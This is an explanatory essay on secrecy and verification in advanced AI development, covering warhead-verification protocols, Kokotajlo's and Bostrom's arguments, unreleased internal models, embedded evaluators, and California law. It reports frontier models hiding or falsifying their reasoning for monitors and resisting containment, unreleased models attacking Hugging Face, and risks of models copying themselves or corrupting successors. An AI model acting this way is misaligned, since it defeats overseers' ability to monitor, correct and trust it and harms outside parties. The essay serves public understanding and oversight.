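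With warheads, the inspector compares a test item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each item, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. In the version that Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the check has four steps:

1. The owner secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If 1,800 neutrons would get through at some point, the preload there is 3,200.
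2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on which item.
3. Both items go in front of the neutron beam, and the new counts add to the preloads.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If both items are genuine, every point on both sets shows about 5,000, which the inspector could have predicted without seeing a warhead.

Suppose the test item is a fake that lets 2,300 neutrons through at that point. With the correct preload, the total is 5,500 instead of 5,000, and the inspector notices the difference. The owner could preload one set with 2,700 so that the fake gives 5,000, but half the time the inspector will use that set on the real warhead and get 4,500. A cheat therefore has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it in five rounds with fresh preloads.

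In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, or its replacement with lead. They published the full proposal in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later carried out a physical demonstration, reported in Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, using arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

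Before the method can be used, somebody must establish that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors might choose one at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a country wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes. An honest owner who makes a mistake with the preloads could also reveal part of the design, since any mismatch shows up in the totals. The method can confirm only the warheads that a country presents. To look for hidden ones, inspectors would still have to search military bases, where Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst.

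### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also give a rival a reason to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the UN's nuclear agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar trade, offering civilian nuclear help to countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

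Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, and that South, which is behind, has a probability p of winning if it races. Its research would also bring it discoveries worth 2 more than they cost, so it will race if there is no pact. If North shares its own lesser discoveries, South gains 20 and North loses 15. A race would also cost North 5 through accidents in South's laboratories. South accepts the pact if:

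20 ≥ 100p + 2, so p ≤ 0.18

North prefers the pact if:

100 − 15 ≥ 100(1 − p) − 5, so p ≥ 0.10

The pact works only if South's chance of winning is between 10 and 18 per cent. If the chance is higher, South would rather race. If it is lower, North has too little to fear and won't share, so South races anyway. Stafford and Trager likewise find that, when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

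Shared knowledge keeps South close enough to start racing again if North breaks the deal, which gives North a reason to go on sharing. If North instead paid South yearly to stop its research, South would eventually fall too far behind to threaten North, and North would stop paying. If North paid everything at once, South could take the money and race. Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing pact can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

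South must still make a large concession by accepting that North will reach the most powerful technology first. A government that expects the winner to dominate it may refuse whatever it is offered. It may also be hard to find knowledge that is valuable enough to share but doesn't help with the forbidden technology. Critics of civilian nuclear assistance have long worried that it spreads the skills needed to make bombs.

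The two sides also need to agree roughly on how far apart they are. In the example, if South has a 15 per cent chance of winning but believes it has a 30 per cent chance, it will turn down a pact that would benefit both sides. North could correct the mistake by proving how far ahead it is, but it would have to give up some secrecy before it had a deal.

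## The dispute over building advanced AI in secret

Leading AI companies have to decide how much to reveal about models that they use but haven't released. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that building the most powerful models in secret would be wrong. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best human at every mental task. He had once thought that openness about AGI would make things worse, and some of the essay's readers still worried that it would.

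### A few people deciding for everyone

Kokotajlo guessed that a major new capability usually existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. The leaders of an AGI project would want to keep their system secret for longer, while using it to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would fear that disclosure could cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, and alert enemies in government who might shut them down.

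If advanced AI were built in secret, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. For example, researchers might propose a redesign that would let them follow the system's reasoning, but it would take a lot of time and money, weaken the system and perhaps not work. Officials would hesitate to ask many outside experts, because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo compares this to the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and expects AGI developers to calculate less and guess more than those physicists did.

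Engineers usually find faults in a new technology by using it. Kokotajlo is most worried about faults that would make an AI system try to hide them. If the system were more capable than its makers and had access to everything they did, one such fault could be catastrophic.

Even if the system did exactly what its makers wanted, it would give them enormous power, which they could use to take over the government. Kokotajlo also suggests that leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up control, and might ask the system how to avoid a trial. The president might not restrain them, because a president who had known about the secret project from the start would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor.

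Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. But a company that fails to hide a system could still keep a rival from obtaining it, because a spy who learns that the system exists may not be able to steal its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

It is unclear whether anyone could keep such a project secret. AI companies need to attract investors and customers, and their data centres are visible from space. But a data centre running AIs that do research looks much like one running AIs that answer customers' questions. AIs may also be better than people at keeping secrets, since a company can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. As they take over more of the research, fewer people need to know about the project.

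### Publish the test results, guard the weights

Kokotajlo does not want companies to release the weights of their best models, which would let terrorists run them. The proposed compromise is for the public to know what the latest systems can do and why their makers think they are safe. Chief executives would promise not to build AGI in secret, and companies would make commitments that such secrecy would break:

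- Once their models reached certain test scores, they would publish the results of their best internal models.
- They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.
- They would publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and keep it up to date.
- They would let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

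Kokotajlo thinks developing advanced AI openly would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. The same few people would make the decisions, but they would hear from more critics. Kokotajlo concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials are likely to exaggerate that danger.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would start an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. The best defence seemed to be for good people to build AGI first. Kokotajlo now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power. The earlier view also treated openness as all or nothing, overlooking compromises like this one.

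### The case for saying less

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the best-known argument that openness could be dangerous. If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, more of them will be close to the front near the end of the race. If a team needs six months to make a working system safe and a competitor is only three months behind, the team would lose its lead by taking those six months. It would also lose its lead by using a safety method that makes its system much slower. With enough competitors that close, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

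Bostrom mainly criticised openness about code and science, which Kokotajlo doesn't propose. He favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, provided it didn't give away too much else. He also gave a reason to involve outsiders. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He thought that revealing capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race.

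Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree more clearly about power. Kokotajlo sees concentrated power as one of the main dangers of secrecy. Bostrom accepted that openness would make it harder for a small group to control the future, but he thought it would also make the world less likely to end up with a single body able to settle its most important conflicts. If advanced technology made attack much easier than defence, he argued, a world without such a body might not survive.

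Some of Kokotajlo's readers worried about American competitors. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn a lot from an announcement even if China already knew what was in it. Published test results would help them see which research was worth copying and raise money for it. Giving thousands of researchers access to a strong model might let competitors train cheaper models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Others replied that people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, and that a credible source is mainly needed for the public, who can otherwise dismiss the reports as hype.

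How much openness helps rivals may decide the matter. Suppose the leader's advantage under secrecy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and the leader does the six months of safety work whenever it can do so and stay ahead. In secret, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if the leader does the work and 50 per cent if it doesn't. Outside scrutiny would cut these risks to 10 and 40 per cent, but openness would also shorten the lead by m months. The leader then has time for the safety work with probability (6 − m)/12, for m up to 6, and the overall risk is:

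0.4 − 0.3 × (6 − m)/12 = 0.25 + 0.025m

The overall risk under secrecy is 35 per cent, so openness is safer if it sets the leader back by less than four months. If scrutiny helped only half as much, the limit would be two months.

Secrecy is useful here only because the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. If the leader would go at full speed regardless of its lead, openness would reduce the risk from 50 to 40 per cent, however much it helped rivals. A company that asks for secrecy to gain time to be careful should therefore be able to explain how it will use that time.

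### Whether rivals are already racing flat out

If rivals were already "racing pretty much as hard as they can", as Kokotajlo put it, news of a leader's progress could not speed them up much. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) provides some evidence about this. It reports that the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, and that day began trying its newest internal model on all the problems in the set that were still open.

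The model ran as many agents, copies that act independently and message one another. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 solved it on 5 September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this cost millions of dollars, and that Sam Altman explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

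The rumour was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. An accurate announcement might have provoked less of a response than the rumour did.

The episode shows that a vague rumour about a rival can redirect a lot of computing power within a day. But OpenAI also had another reason to try, because the model had been doing unusually well on tests since its training began on 28 August. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says it assigned agents to every version of the problem.

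Kokotajlo's claim is about how fast companies develop AI, not how they choose mathematical problems. OpenAI presumably had other uses for the computers, so the rumour could have sped up its mathematics without speeding up its AI research. A better test would compare a company's training schedule and research budget before and after a rival's announcement, but companies don't usually publish those.

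Other evidence suggests that companies aren't going as fast as they can. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for another model to improve security. Delaying training probably slows research, though delaying a release may not. A company that has chosen to go slower could change its mind if it heard that a rival was ahead.

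### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

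The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This resembles the self-concealing fault that Kokotajlo feared. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the companies did not dismiss the concern, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

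One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies that build them. A company could still sell products made with such a model. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse and for competitors to copy, but it would leave the most capable technology with a handful of companies, which was Kokotajlo's other objection to secrecy.

Building advanced AI in secret would not necessarily protect the public from accidents. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and said the company's responsibility includes its own use of models. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The people affected had no say in whether OpenAI used those models internally.

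The companies have not hidden these models completely. In an August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, which its staff used heavily for programming and generating data and which it had no plans to release. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also said that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in the models. OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes proof as a way to inform the world about the pace of progress.

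Kokotajlo had expected stronger models to be a closely guarded secret known to a few teams. Instead, the public knows they exist and has seen some of their most impressive results. But a company has more commercial reason to advertise a mathematical proof than a failed safety test, so the public may learn more about what the models can do than about how dangerous they are.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

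Companies have begun to let outside researchers examine some unreleased models. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Long before that point, a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. The Hugging Face attack also came from an earlier stage of development. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors its models, since a model that is safe under close supervision may be dangerous without it.

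METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an early trial in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge whether an omission matters without learning what was left out.

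Anthropic went further in October, when it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. The following month, a METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for regulation.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their work.

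The evaluators' access to OpenAI has considerable limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complains that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

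Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what the public will and won't learn. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can say so if this seriously affected its conclusions.

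But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because the ban applies whatever the findings are, the public can't infer anything from Transluce's silence about an internal model, just as it can't from a consistent refusal to confirm or deny.

These programmes partly address Kokotajlo's worry about insiders checking their own work. Outsiders may notice a mistaken assumption that everyone in the company shares, and a board committee that reads their findings can press executives to act. The programmes also address some of Bostrom's concerns, because a few evaluators bound by confidentiality reveal much less to competitors than a public announcement would. But a team of six is far smaller than a group of 10,000 researchers, and it may run short of time if it has to wait for the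 company to approve each request.

The programmes do much less to stop people from using AI to gain power over others. Apollo and Transluce look for models that deceive people or resist control, and a model that faithfully helped executives gain power over everyone else could pass those tests. An evaluator who found something alarming could tell the board, and perhaps the public, but could not order the company to stop using the model. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight.

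### What the law requires

Most of this access depends on agreements that companies made voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosure about internal uses of AI. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

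The public doesn't see the summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. A company must publish a report on a model when it releases that model, so a model it never releases may never have one. The European Union's AI Act also deals mainly with models that companies put on the market. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable federal law.

California's act also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This helps with Kokotajlo's fear that whistleblowers would face retaliation, but they may still have trouble convincing anyone. An employee who says an internal model is dangerously powerful can sound like a company promoting its product, and the test results that would settle the question may be confidential.

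State officials will at least be able to compare the company's summaries with what an employee tells them. But the act gives them no power to approve or forbid the internal use of a model. They can seek penalties if a company misleads them or breaks its own published rules, but not because they think those rules allow too much risk.
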